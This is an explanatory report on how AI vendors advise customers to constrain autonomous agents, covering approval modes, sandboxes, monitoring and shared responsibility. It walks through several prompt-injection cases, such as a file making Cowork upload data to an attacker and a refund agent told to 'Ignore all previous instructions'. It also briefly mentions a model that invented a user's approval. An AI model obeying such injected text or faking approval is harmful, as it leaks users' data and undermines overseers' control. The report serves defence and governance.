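Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes often about AI security, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts. He worries more about prompt injection than accidents. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation and describes an attack that might still work. A malicious software package could tell the agent to download files with a tool that secretly steals data before running the package's tests. The command would look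 like ordinary setup, so it is hard to see how a classifier that judges commands would catch it. Willison would rather keep harmful tools and valuable data out of the agent's reach.

### What users do with the settings

In its February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic scored a random sample of tool calls from thousands of its API customers. The researchers also used Claude Code's records, which let them follow whole sessions, though almost all of these involved software. They relied on Claude's classifications because privacy rules kept them from reading the conversations.

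Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less flattering interpretation, that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The reasons Claude inferred for people's interruptions don't show which interpretation is right. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being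 slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but many users were probably just trying to get the work done. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough to watch, but the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In the API data, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones.

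Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each message set off about ten actions on average. These findings fit with the large share of plans that users reject, and suggest that customers with limited attention should spend more of it on the plan than on individual commands. But a sensible plan can still lead to a reckless command, so reviewing plans does not replace limiting access.

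Direct evidence suggests that many customers do not follow the advice. Anthropic reported in August that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which it recommends only for isolated environments. It did not say how many of these sessions ran in a container or virtual machine. Even if half did, about one interactive session in eight would have run without checks or adequate isolation. Among active command-line users, 48% had written standing rules that allowed any shell command or were nearly as broad. Manual mode applies such rules, although auto mode ignores them, so many people who thought they were approving their agent's commands had already approved most of the dangerous ones.

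Usage logs do not record whether someone who approved everything was watching the screen or was away. They may also omit a colleague's review of the finished work, and the June study could not establish whether anyone later used the code. In the study of tool calls, Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the estimates of involvement as upper limits. The studies of Claude Code sessions covered only interactive use, so they exclude runs like the billing agent's night run. The February study also predates auto mode. New users now start with automated approval, so the gradual growth of trust that Anthropic observed may have resulted partly from the old default.

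Anthropic uses its findings to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The experiment with paid testers later strengthened this argument. The argument is strongest for software, where people can test the result and restore an earlier version. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring may develop more slowly, or differently, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Stopping an agent after it has emailed 5,000 customers also achieves much less than stopping it after a bad edit, which a developer can reverse.

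### Claude Cowork and users who cannot read commands

In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which uses much the same agent as Claude Code for office work such as sorting files and writing reports. On its help page, Anthropic advised users to monitor Claude for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. Simon Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, objected that it was not "fair" to ask this of "regular non-programmer users". He credited Anthropic with being honest that its defences could not guarantee safety, and admitted that he habitually ran Claude Code with its permission checks off.

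The objection seems right, because a user has to know what a normal action looks like to notice a suspicious one. A shell command that deletes temporary files can differ by only a few characters from one that deletes everything. An attacker will also try to make a malicious action look ordinary.

By May, Anthropic had taken a similar position, writing that a non-technical worker shouldn't have to judge shell commands. Where approval requires expertise the typical user lacks, it said, administrators should set a boundary that is "absolute and always-on". The first version of Cowork ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Claude could see only the folders the user had selected, and the user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. Claude Code has a process outside its sandbox that can approve exceptions, but the original Cowork design had none,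 so neither user fatigue nor a persuasive instruction could lead to an exception.

Cowork's network filter still left a gap, because it had to allow traffic to Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address, and a user watching for strange websites would have had little chance of noticing it. Anthropic fixed the problem by rejecting requests that carried anyone else's key.

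Cowork has since moved to the cloud, but Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* still contains the sentence Willison criticised. The page now adds that users shouldn't expect to check every command, and it lists warning signs that an accountant could reasonably spot, such as Claude opening files the user never mentioned or expanding the task. It also recommends manual approval for sensitive accounts, unfamiliar tools and actions that would be hard to undo, such as sending messages or making purchases.

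Anthropic gives stricter advice for scheduled tasks because they may run when nobody is watching. It tells users not to schedule anything that handles sensitive data, sends messages, spends money or does other things that are difficult to reverse. The billing agent's night run would break most of these rules. A company could instead schedule the agent to find errors overnight and prepare a list of corrections for someone to approve in the morning.

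The isolation now protects the user's computer and network from the code that Claude runs, but Claude can still act outside it through email, a browser or other applications the user connects. When Claude controls the screen directly, there is no sandbox between it and the user's applications, and the usual prompt before permanent deletion doesn't apply. Anthropic therefore still asks non-technical users to watch closely in one of the riskiest parts of the product, and tells them that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf.

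An employer can make some of these decisions for individual users. *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, which the US college Dartmouth wrote for its own users, tells them to keep financial records, passwords and personal data out of any folder Claude can access, and to consult the data's owner when appropriate. Users don't need to know what prompt injection looks like to follow that rule.

### Advice that pulls both ways

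Some customers complain that their agents act too freely, and others that their agents keep stopping. To serve both, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes two sample instructions for how Claude should handle unclear requests. One is to infer the most useful action and take it. The other is to offer information and recommendations, and to make changes only when the user explicitly asks.

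Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section for customers who approve steps or write approval rules, and another for those whose agents "ask for approvals they don't need, or hold back routine work". It also suggests wording to keep the model from ending a long task early, for example by giving up at an ordinary obstacle like a timeout. The suggested instruction is to avoid stopping "while you still owe work the user asked for".

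Each piece of advice is reasonable alone, but they can conflict within a single job. Anthropic tells Cowork users to approve hard-to-reverse actions manually, and it trains Claude to pause when a request is ambiguous. But auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Persistence also contributed to the problem behind the Mythos Preview warning. An agent told to persist has to recognize that it should work around a timeout but not a refused permission.

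A customer can avoid much of the conflict by setting the level of caution for each kind of action instead of for the whole agent. The billing company could let its agent correct small invoice errors without asking but require approval for every deletion. It should put the approval rule in the permission settings, because Claude Code can lose an instruction from the conversation when it condenses a long session. A deny rule applies in every mode, even bypass, but it works by matching the command. An agent may find another command with the same effect, which a database credential that cannot delete records would also block.

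## OpenAI's advice to businesses and users that run its agents

OpenAI began publishing advice about agents when its main model, GPT-4, could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. In December 2023, the white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues) proposed seven practices for the companies and people who would build and use agents. Much of its advice remains in OpenAI's current products and documentation, though OpenAI now carries out some of the practices itself and leaves others to customers.

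### The 2023 white paper

Shavit and colleagues divide responsibility among three parties. The model developer trains the model. The system deployer builds and runs the product around it, including writing its standing instructions and connecting its tools. The user starts the agent and gives it a goal. One company can have several roles. In the example of a scheduling assistant built on OpenAI's platform, OpenAI is the developer and shares the deployer's role with the firm that made the app. That firm is both OpenAI's customer and a vendor to its own users.

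To show how several parties can share responsibility for a harm, Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, and the deployer could have made the agent ask before buying anything. The user could have refused to let a system known to be unreliable spend money, and the airline could have required a human to confirm the sale. Each can blame the others, and the loss may fall on someone who could not reasonably have prevented it. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, but they make no strong recommendation about who that should be.

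OpenAI's first recommendation is to evaluate whether the agent suits the task. This is hard for long tasks because rare errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step job without a mistake only about 60% of the time. OpenAI suggests testing the parts of a job separately, prioritizing risky actions such as payments, and then testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use.

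Another practice is to constrain the agent's actions and require approval for the most serious ones, such as a large irreversible payment. A deployer could also make an agent time out until a person reauthorises it. Shavit and colleagues worried that users with many requests to approve would become a "rubber stamp", and asked whether a minimum review time would help. They also noted that an agent forbidden to do something might email a person and persuade them to do it instead.

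The developer is mainly responsible for the model's default behaviour. The model should assume, for example, that users would rather not spend money, and when in doubt choose the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal. These defaults alone might have prevented the trip to Japan. The model should ask users when it is unsure what they want, but not so often that it annoys them.

Legibility means that the user can see what the agent did and why. Shavit and colleagues recommend recording every action, and argue that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those they approve beforehand. They are more cautious about the model's written reasoning, which may not be the reasoning it relied on. Since few users will read long logs, they also propose automatic monitoring by a second AI system. This could double the computing cost, and an injected instruction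 that hijacks the agent might hijack the monitor too. Anthropic later tried to avoid such hijacking of the monitor in Claude Code by hiding the contents of files and web pages from its classifier.

Attributability could come from giving each agent an identifier that traces back to an accountable person, which a bank or shop could require before doing business with the agent. Interruptibility means that the user can always stop the agent, ideally without causing new problems. For example, if the user stops an agent that has sent two of five meeting invitations, a script prepared in advance could tell those two people that the meeting might not happen.

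Shavit and colleagues called the seven practices insufficient and followed each with a list of open questions. They deliberately left out how to stop attackers from hijacking agents, which they expected to be a significant challenge requiring new practices. They were right, and prompt injection, a common form of such attacks, is now prominent in OpenAI's warnings to users.

### Advice to companies that build agents

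*Safety in building agents*, OpenAI's main safety page for developers, has no date, but it recommends GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, so parts of it probably predate the GPT-6 models. Its firmest instruction is for developers who connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services. They should "always enable tool approvals so end users can review and confirm every operation", including operations that only read data.

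Few companies could follow this rule literally. The billing agent in the earlier example took 20,000 actions a month. At ten seconds each, approving them all would take about 56 hours, and approval fatigue would make many of those approvals worthless. The company would also have to give up the night run or pay someone to approve actions overnight. OpenAI doesn't apply the rule to its own personal agents, which can read connected sources without a request from the user. As with Claude Code, requiring approval only for changes that are hard to undo would be more workable.

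The same page covers an agent that offers a refund it shouldn't or deletes information by mistake. OpenAI says the "best way" to reduce this risk is to write better prompts, with clear policies and examples. That is good advice for judgement calls, such as whether a late delivery deserves a refund. A payment tool that rejects refunds over $50 is a more reliable way to limit their size, because the limit applies even if the model misreads the policy or an attacker persuades it to ignore the policy.

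OpenAI's advice on testing is closer to the white paper. In *Safety best practices*, also undated, OpenAI tells developers to attack their applications with a wide range of inputs and to use human oversight. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends setting up evaluations first, reaching the accuracy target with the best available models, and then trying smaller models to save money and time. A company that follows this order should repeat its security tests after switching to a smaller model, which can match the old one on routine invoices but be easier to trick.

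ChatGPT's design gives some protection to businesses that use it without building their own agent. Only a workspace's owners or administrators can add a custom MCP app, according to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, and each employee must then link their own account before using it. OpenAI tells administrators to monitor for prompt injection when they use this feature. A large firm may have a security team to do this, but in a ten-person company the administrator may be the person who set up the subscription.

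### Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has two main controls. The sandbox mode determines what Codex can do, such as where it can write files, and the approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, an undated documentation page, network access is off by default, and on a developer's own computer the operating system typically confines Codex to the current project. The cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages. Before the agent starts work, a setup phase can use the network to install the software a project needs.

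These defaults are stricter than Claude Code's in one respect, because they isolate the agent even if the developer never reads OpenAI's advice, while Claude Code users have to add the sandbox themselves.

Codex can also send approval requests to an automatic reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the kinds of action the reviewer should block, including sending credentials to untrusted destinations, searching for login tokens and taking destructive actions that risk irreversible damage. But commands that the sandbox already permits and tool calls within the allowed policy go ahead without review. Claude Code's auto mode checks most shell commands, so it catches more kinds of mistake but also has more chances to interrupt good work. With Codex, customers have to be careful about what they allow in advance. If the billing company has already allowed the agent's database tool, a mass deletion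 through that tool may never reach the reviewer.

Codex users can turn off both approvals and the sandbox with a command that has "dangerously" in its name and is nicknamed "yolo". *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026), an independent guide from March, recommends the command only where a container already isolates the agent. Anthropic gives the same advice about bypass mode.

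OpenAI has since become more doubtful about relying on isolation alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, showed why the company should not rely only on sandboxing to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external deployments. The lesson concerned OpenAI's own systems, and released models have had more safety training than those in development. Even so, a customer who runs Codex in a container without approvals should at least keep valuable credentials out of the container and record what the agent does.

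### ChatGPT agent and Atlas

OpenAI's advice to individuals changed as its agents gained access to more of their accounts. When the company launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended giving agents "the minimum access required to complete a task". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent* reports that he also considered the product unsuitable for high-risk or privacy-sensitive uses. Process Excellence Network's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT agent that performs complex, multistep tasks* quotes OpenAI's own launch advice, which was to weigh the tradeoffs and disable connectors, the links to services such as email, when a task did not need them. OpenAI now marks its *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) as outdated.

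In an explanation of prompt injection written for users, OpenAI describes an attack through an email connector. The attacker emails someone who has given an agent access to their inbox for an ordinary task, and the message tricks the model into finding and sharing the user's bank statements. Disabling the connector would prevent the attack, but the agent could then no longer do the task.

In October 2025 OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, publicly discussed the same risk for Atlas, the company's web browser with a built-in agent (Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*). OpenAI later updated the agent after its automated attack testing uncovered a new class of injections. It described prompt injection as "a long-term AI security challenge" and compared it to online scams, which also keep changing. The comparison is apt, except that people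 can learn to recognise scams sent to them but have much less chance of spotting an injection that only their agent reads.

OpenAI also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on features with dangers that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. In an undated help page, the company advises users to turn these features on only if they "understand and are comfortable with the additional risks", and says its standard warranties do not cover them. Unlike advice in a long document, the label is visible when users decide whether to turn a feature on. But a user who has never heard of prompt injection can be comfortable with the risk without understanding it.

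### Dots

Dots are personal agents that keep working between conversations. OpenAI launched them on 29 September 2026 and opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, on 2 December. A dot has its own browser and cloud computer and can use the apps its owner connects. One tester's dot found an unbilled article, prepared the invoice and sent it after the tester approved, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*.

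OpenAI built several of its earlier recommendations into the product. When a dot looks for useful information without a request, it can read permitted sources and save private notes, but its research tools cannot send messages, change content in apps or control a browser. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports that users cannot override these limits with Custom Rules, the settings that specify what their dot may do on its own. The limits apply least privilege without any setup by the user, and they are strictest for the work that people are least likely to be watching.

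Purchases have a similarly firm control. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December, OpenAI promises users of its new Wallet that "You review and approve every purchase", and that neither the dot nor the shop sees the card details. The approval step would probably have prevented the trip to Japan, because a person who expects to pay for flour and cream cheese is very likely to notice an airfare. Purchase approvals work better than most permission prompts because they are fairly rare and the item and price are nearly everything the user needs to decide.

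A ChatGPT dot can fill in a saved password with the user's permission. OpenAI says the model doesn't see passwords stored in 1Password, a password manager. After one approval, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Someone who approves a login to check a delivery date may not realise that the dot can still open the account next week. OpenAI acknowledges that its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it.

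Dots, ChatGPT and Codex also share app permissions, so an inbox that someone connected for an occasional question can become available to an agent that is always on. Disconnecting the inbox stops new access but does not erase what the dot has already saved. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* notes that when Plus subscribers got access, users could not delete individual memories and had to delete the whole dot to clear them. A malicious instruction that reached a dot's private notes during read-only research could therefore be hard for the dot's owner to find, though any later action would still have to pass OpenAI's checks.

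Altman's 2025 advice to give an agent minimum access is hard to reconcile with how OpenAI now promotes Dots. The company suggests that a dot could catch a scheduling conflict or an unexpected rise in an internet bill, which requires it to regularly read calendars and bills. OpenAI also advertises more than 10,000 plugins and offers to connect health and financial information. A user who connects only what a single task needs will be safer but lose much of what the product is for.

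### Safeguards in the system cards

OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 Operator, a browsing agent that preceded ChatGPT agent, matches risks to controls in the product. Operator asked for confirmation before completing transactions, refused the riskiest tasks, and had a "Watch Mode" that required supervision on sensitive sites such as email. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes additional safeguards for ChatGPT agent, which reached more users and could run commands in a terminal. These controls help customers more than a general warning would because they work even for people who haven't read the system card.

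OpenAI announced the main change in risk for the GPT-6 generation in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026. It rated Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Like Anthropic's risk rating for Mythos Preview, this rating does not cover ordinary accidents. Still, the billing company could reasonably conclude that weak internal security, such as an old password left in a shared folder, would not stop such an agent for long.

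OpenAI also has a system card for Dots, which it says explains how it tests protections such as having a dot draft an email and wait for approval before sending it. Customers need that kind of evidence because a dot's reliability in waiting matters more to them than OpenAI's intentions.

### The seven practices in current products

| 2023 practice | Built into products | Advice to customers | No obvious successor |
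|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability for the task | | Run evaluations; attack your own application | |
| Limits and approvals | Codex sandbox; purchase approvals in Dots | Keep tool approvals on; give minimum access | Regular time-outs until a person reauthorises the agent |
| Default behaviour | Rules for when Dots act or ask | Write clear policies or Custom Rules | |
| Legibility | Activity view in Dots | | |
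| Automatic monitoring | Monitoring of most deployments; a check before Dots act | Administrators watch for prompt injection | |
| Attributability | Signed web requests from ChatGPT agent | | An identifier that leads back to the user |
| Interruptibility | Pausing an agent; stopping a dot's tasks | | A prepared fallback for half-finished work |

No practice has disappeared entirely, but three have lost their more demanding parts. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that the agent signs its web requests, which helps a website recognise the agent but does not name an accountable person. An identifier that did so would need shops, banks and other vendors to cooperate, so OpenAI could hardly have introduced one alone. It has less excuse for what is missing on fallbacks. A user can stop a dot halfway through rearranging a volunteer rota, but may then have to work out which volunteers it has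 already told.

Evaluation is the only practice for which OpenAI relies entirely on advice. This is partly unavoidable because it cannot know what counts as a correct invoice at every company, but customers still depend on OpenAI for the error rates that only a vendor can measure well.

### What a company and a person can carry out

A company building an agent can follow most of OpenAI's advice if it is willing to pay for the work. For example, it can test a billing agent on a copy of the database, limit the agent's credentials and have an engineer attack it with fake complaint emails. The weakest safeguard is likely to be approval by the company's users, who may know less than the company does about what the agent is asking them to approve.

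Someone who connects an inbox and a bank card to a dot has no test copy of either. They can approve purchases, read a draft before it goes out, disconnect an app and stop a task, but they cannot realistically measure how often the dot makes mistakes or inspect every web page it reads for hidden instructions. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* examined OpenAI's claim, made about an earlier agent, that "you're always in control", and argued that users deserve to know whether companies design these services for people in the real world. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* uses the same phrase as a heading. The claim is largely true for purchases but much less convincing for a saved memory that the user cannot delete separately.

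Custom Rules give individuals more control, but also more work. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* suggests telling the dot that a budget is a limit, not permission to spend, and that approving one message does not approve later ones. Both rules are sensible, but to write them, a user has to anticipate how an agent might misread ordinary instructions, which the white paper treats as the deployer's job. OpenAI knows far more about these misreadings than a new subscriber does, so it should make the most common rules the default.

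Even a careful user can misjudge how far a permission extends. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes how Matt Robb, who makes videos about technology, asked Muse, Meta's personal agent, to help him sell things online. Muse sent his home address to everyone who made an offer. Robb first thought that the agent had acted without permission, then realised that he had ticked "allow always" instead of "allow one time" on a message template that contained the address. OpenAI says that Dots are now less likely to ask for permission that the user has already given. This should reduce approval fatigue, but it also makes a mistake in the first approval more harmful. An expiry date on standing permissions and a plain statement of what each one covers would help.

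Administrators can make some of these decisions for employees who use Dots at work. Enterprise administrators can separately turn off a dot's cloud browser, network access and cloud computer. Dots were off by default for Enterprise customers in September but have been on by default since 2 December. Use is free until 13 January 2027, partly so that companies can work out "what controls your teams need". A cautious company would turn Dots off until it had done that, but if a company missed the announcement, its employees may connect their work email before anyone has chosen the controls.

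## Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta: matching controls to autonomy

Cloud customers have long left well-protected services open to attack by choosing the wrong settings. Providers usually respond with a shared responsibility model, which is a published division of security duties between provider and customer. Under its *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), protects its data centres, its hardware and the software that lets many customers share one machine. A customer who rents a virtual server must install security updates on its operating system and configure its firewall. *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies the same division to AWS's platform for running agents, making AWS responsible for security "of the cloud" and the customer for security "in the cloud".

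Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* explains how the customer's share of responsibility varies across three types of service. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents computers and manages everything from the operating system up. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also maintains the operating system, and the customer manages the application it builds. With software as a service (SaaS), such as web-based email, the provider runs the whole application.

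Customers who choose a more fully managed service have less to secure, but Microsoft lists four duties they always keep: protecting their data, controlling who has access, securing the devices people connect with, and choosing safe settings. For example, a thief could steal a billing clerk's password from an infected laptop and download every customer's records even if the provider's servers worked as intended.

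### Microsoft's three layers

An undated Microsoft documentation page also divides AI into three layers. The platform layer is the model and the infrastructure it runs on, including filters for harmful inputs and outputs. The application layer is the product around the model, including its data sources and plugins, and roughly corresponds to an agent's harness and tools. The usage layer covers who may use the product, what they do with it and how the organisation trains them.

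| Type of service | Platform | Application | Usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaS, such as Copilot | Microsoft | Microsoft builds it; the customer configures it | Customer |
| PaaS, such as Azure's AI services | Mostly Microsoft; shared for model design and tuning | Customer | Customer |
| IaaS, with the customer's own model | Microsoft supplies the infrastructure; the customer secures the model | Customer | Customer |

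Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products such as Copilot, move to platform as a service (PaaS) only when those products don't meet a need, and build their own models only if they have deep expertise. This is good advice for a ten-person company, which would struggle to secure its own model.

Microsoft also makes customers responsible for handling prompt injection through input checks, access controls and monitoring, though only the developer can train the model to ignore hidden instructions.

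The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, divides that risk more fairly. CoSAI's governing board approved version 1.0 on 26 May. In the framework's example, an injected instruction makes a chatbot reveal personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for how vulnerable the model was to the injection and for documenting that weakness, and the platform provider for keeping different customers' systems apart. The application developer is responsible for the missing guardrails, and the organisation that deployed the chatbot for deciding which data it could reach.

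Microsoft divides responsibility by type of service, regardless of how freely the AI acts. An assistant that drafts a reply to a complaint and an agent that cancels the account can be the same type of service, with the same formal duties. SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, says that customers of Agent 365, Microsoft's platform for governing agents, decide what their agents may do and own the outcomes of actions "taken under human authority". GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has a contract clause headed "Shared Responsibility". It is unclear who owns the outcome when an agent exceeds its authority, for example by inventing a user's approval, as Anthropic caught Mythos 5 doing.

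### Amazon's four scopes

AWS ties the customer's duties more closely to what the agent does. Its November 2025 guidance, *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, distinguishes agency (what an agent has permission to do) from autonomy (how far it acts without a person).

The matrix has four levels, or scopes, which AWS illustrates with an agent that arranges meetings. In Scope 1 the agent can only look at calendars and suggest a time. In Scope 2 it can send the invitation once a person approves. In Scope 3 a person asks for a meeting and the agent books it without asking for approval. In Scope 4 the agent reads in the summary of an earlier meeting that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books the session without being asked.

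The billing agent is in Scope 3 if an employee starts the night run before going home, and in Scope 4 if incoming complaints trigger it. A run that starts automatically at midnight is harder to classify, because AWS counts "predefined conditions" as a Scope 4 trigger but also allows a Scope 3 agent to start from a workflow that people manage.

AWS lists controls in six areas for each scope. The table shows how the main additions apply to the billing agent, starting from a Scope 2 version in which a person approves every change.

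| Area | To work unapproved once started (Scope 3) | To start its own work (Scope 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A login of its own, and a record of whose authority it is using | Continuous checks that it is the agent the company approved |
| Data and memory | Extra permissions only while a task needs them | Access that adapts to the agent's behaviour |
| Logging | Every action and the reasoning behind it, over the whole session | Automatic analysis that links related incidents |
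| Agent controls | An isolated container; sandboxed tool calls | Anomaly detection and automatic containment |
| Limits | Automatic safety checks during the run; caps on resources | Limits that adjust to circumstances |
| Coordination | Control over tools the agent chooses and several systems at once | Control over work with other agents and newly found services |

AWS also recommends automated kill switches for Scope 3 and, for Scope 4, a human override that the agent can't tamper with. The billing company has few of these controls. It gave the agent a standing credential that can delete records, and at night only an automatic kill switch would act quickly enough to help.

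AWS advises customers to start in Scope 1 or 2 and move up as their confidence and security skills grow. That seems wise, given that Amazon had an outage involving its own coding agent, Kiro. AWS's web page for the framework, *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, still had the same four scopes and six areas in July 2026.

AWS distinguishes agency from autonomy, but its scopes increase both together. Safin and Balta's legislation scanner therefore has no obvious place, because its autonomy belongs in Scope 4 but its agency is close to Scope 1. Within a month, Huang (2025) proposed a multi-dimensional version in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*. Some of AWS's recommended controls are also too vague to act on. For example, a billing company would have trouble telling whether it had "self-healing security".

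AWS's more recent advice is easier to follow. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which summarises the company's answer to a January 2026 request from NIST, recommends putting a "security box" around the agent. Fixed controls outside the model determine which tools the agent can use, which operations it can perform and what data it can reach. A prompt injection that manipulates the model does not change those controls.

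AWS also argues that agents should earn autonomy. At first, a person decides on every high-consequence action. The company deploying the agent records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened, then relaxes the approval requirement for one type of operation at a time. Unlike OpenAI's safety page for developers, AWS warns against requiring approval for everything, because approval fatigue shifts liability to "humans who have been placed in a position to fail".

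Showing that an agent is reliable enough to act autonomously can take a long time when the risky action is uncommon. To be 95% confident that fewer than one account merge in 1,000 is wrong, the billing company would need about 3,000 merges in a row without an error. If the agent proposes 200 merges a month, that takes 15 months. AWS recommends testing again after model updates, so the company might have to start over before it finished. It could collect 3,000 decisions on ordinary invoice corrections within a week or two, but they would be weak evidence of how accurately the agent merges accounts.

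### Google's principles and the work left to customers

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) sets out three principles. Agents must have well-defined human controllers, their powers must have limits, and people must be able to observe their actions and, where feasible, their planning.

The principle about controllers requires a system to distinguish its user's instructions from other text the agent reads. The system should also get a person's confirmation before critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting large amounts of data. In a version for business customers, Google Cloud adds that a job too complex for a person to oversee should be split among several agents. This may make each agent easier to follow, but someone still has to watch how the agents affect one another.

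Google's principle of limited powers, which a reviewer on Shostack + Friends Blog mocked as obvious, is more demanding than it sounds because Díaz and colleagues want permissions to change with the task. The billing agent should not be able to delete accounts while it answers a query about an invoice, even if it will need that power an hour later to merge duplicates.

They enforce the limits with a policy engine, ordinary software outside the model that checks each action before it happens. For example, it could block any purchase over $500 and request confirmation for those between $100 and $500. But fixed rules don't account well for context. An agent that reads a document and then sends an email might be delivering a summary its user wanted or leaking the document to a thief. Díaz and colleagues therefore add AI models that look for suspicious inputs and plans, though they concede that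 these models can't guarantee anything.

They also recognise that agents can do harm without an attacker. If a user asks an agent to "email Mike" about a project, it may pick the wrong Mike and send him confidential information. Asking the user to confirm the full address might prevent this, but a spending limit would not.

Google itself built most of the controls in its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model that vetoes actions unrelated to the user's goal. Like Claude Code's classifier, it doesn't receive web content that could contain hidden instructions. Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for a task and shows each step in a log. The agent needs confirmation before it opens a banking site or signs in with a saved password, and it is supposed to pause before making a payment or sending a message.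 Google launched the site limits without the planned distinction between read-only sites and sites where the agent can also click and type.

Google Cloud's *Govern your agents*, as it stood in late November 2026, lists six setup steps for businesses that build agents on Google's platform. The customer gives each agent an identity, registers the tools it may use, grants it access to them, sets up a filter for injections and data leaks, and writes plain-language rules for how the agent uses tools. Finally, the customer deploys a gateway that enforces these policies on the traffic passing through it.

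By default, Google's access policies block every connection that the customer hasn't explicitly allowed. This is a good default because if a customer forgets to set permissions, the agent won't work, which is safer than letting it reach everything. But the gateway comes last, and customers can first run its access controls in an audit mode that reports what they would have blocked. If a company never leaves audit mode, the controls will record these actions without preventing them.

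*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a case very close to the billing agent, in which a customer with a damaged $149 order tells a refund agent to ignore its instructions and pay $10,000. Saboo and Dong argue, correctly, that a line in the prompt forbidding refunds above the order total is not a security boundary. In their design, each agent signs its database entries with its own key, any code it writes runs in a sandbox without network access, and its requests are checked against fixed rules outside the model.

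Their sample code also shows how easily such rules go wrong. It blocks a list of suspicious phrases, but the example attack begins "Ignore all previous instructions", which matches none of them. A later check would stop the $10,000 refund because it blocks any order change that doesn't contain the text "149.00". But it would allow a refund of $10,149.00, which does contain that text. The signature would not help, since the tricked agent would sign the refund itself. Saboo and Dong present the code as a demonstration, and a developer could fix the refund check by comparing the refund and the order total as numbers, but a small company in a hurry might copy the code as it is.

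### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's advice is much quicker to apply. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent that works unsupervised should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta published the rule on 31 October 2025, drawing on a similar policy for the Chromium browser and on Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta". Meta intends it to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. To steal data, for example, an attacker has to get an instruction to the agent, have the agent access valuable data, and get that data out. Removing any one of the properties prevents the theft, even if the model doesn't notice the attack.

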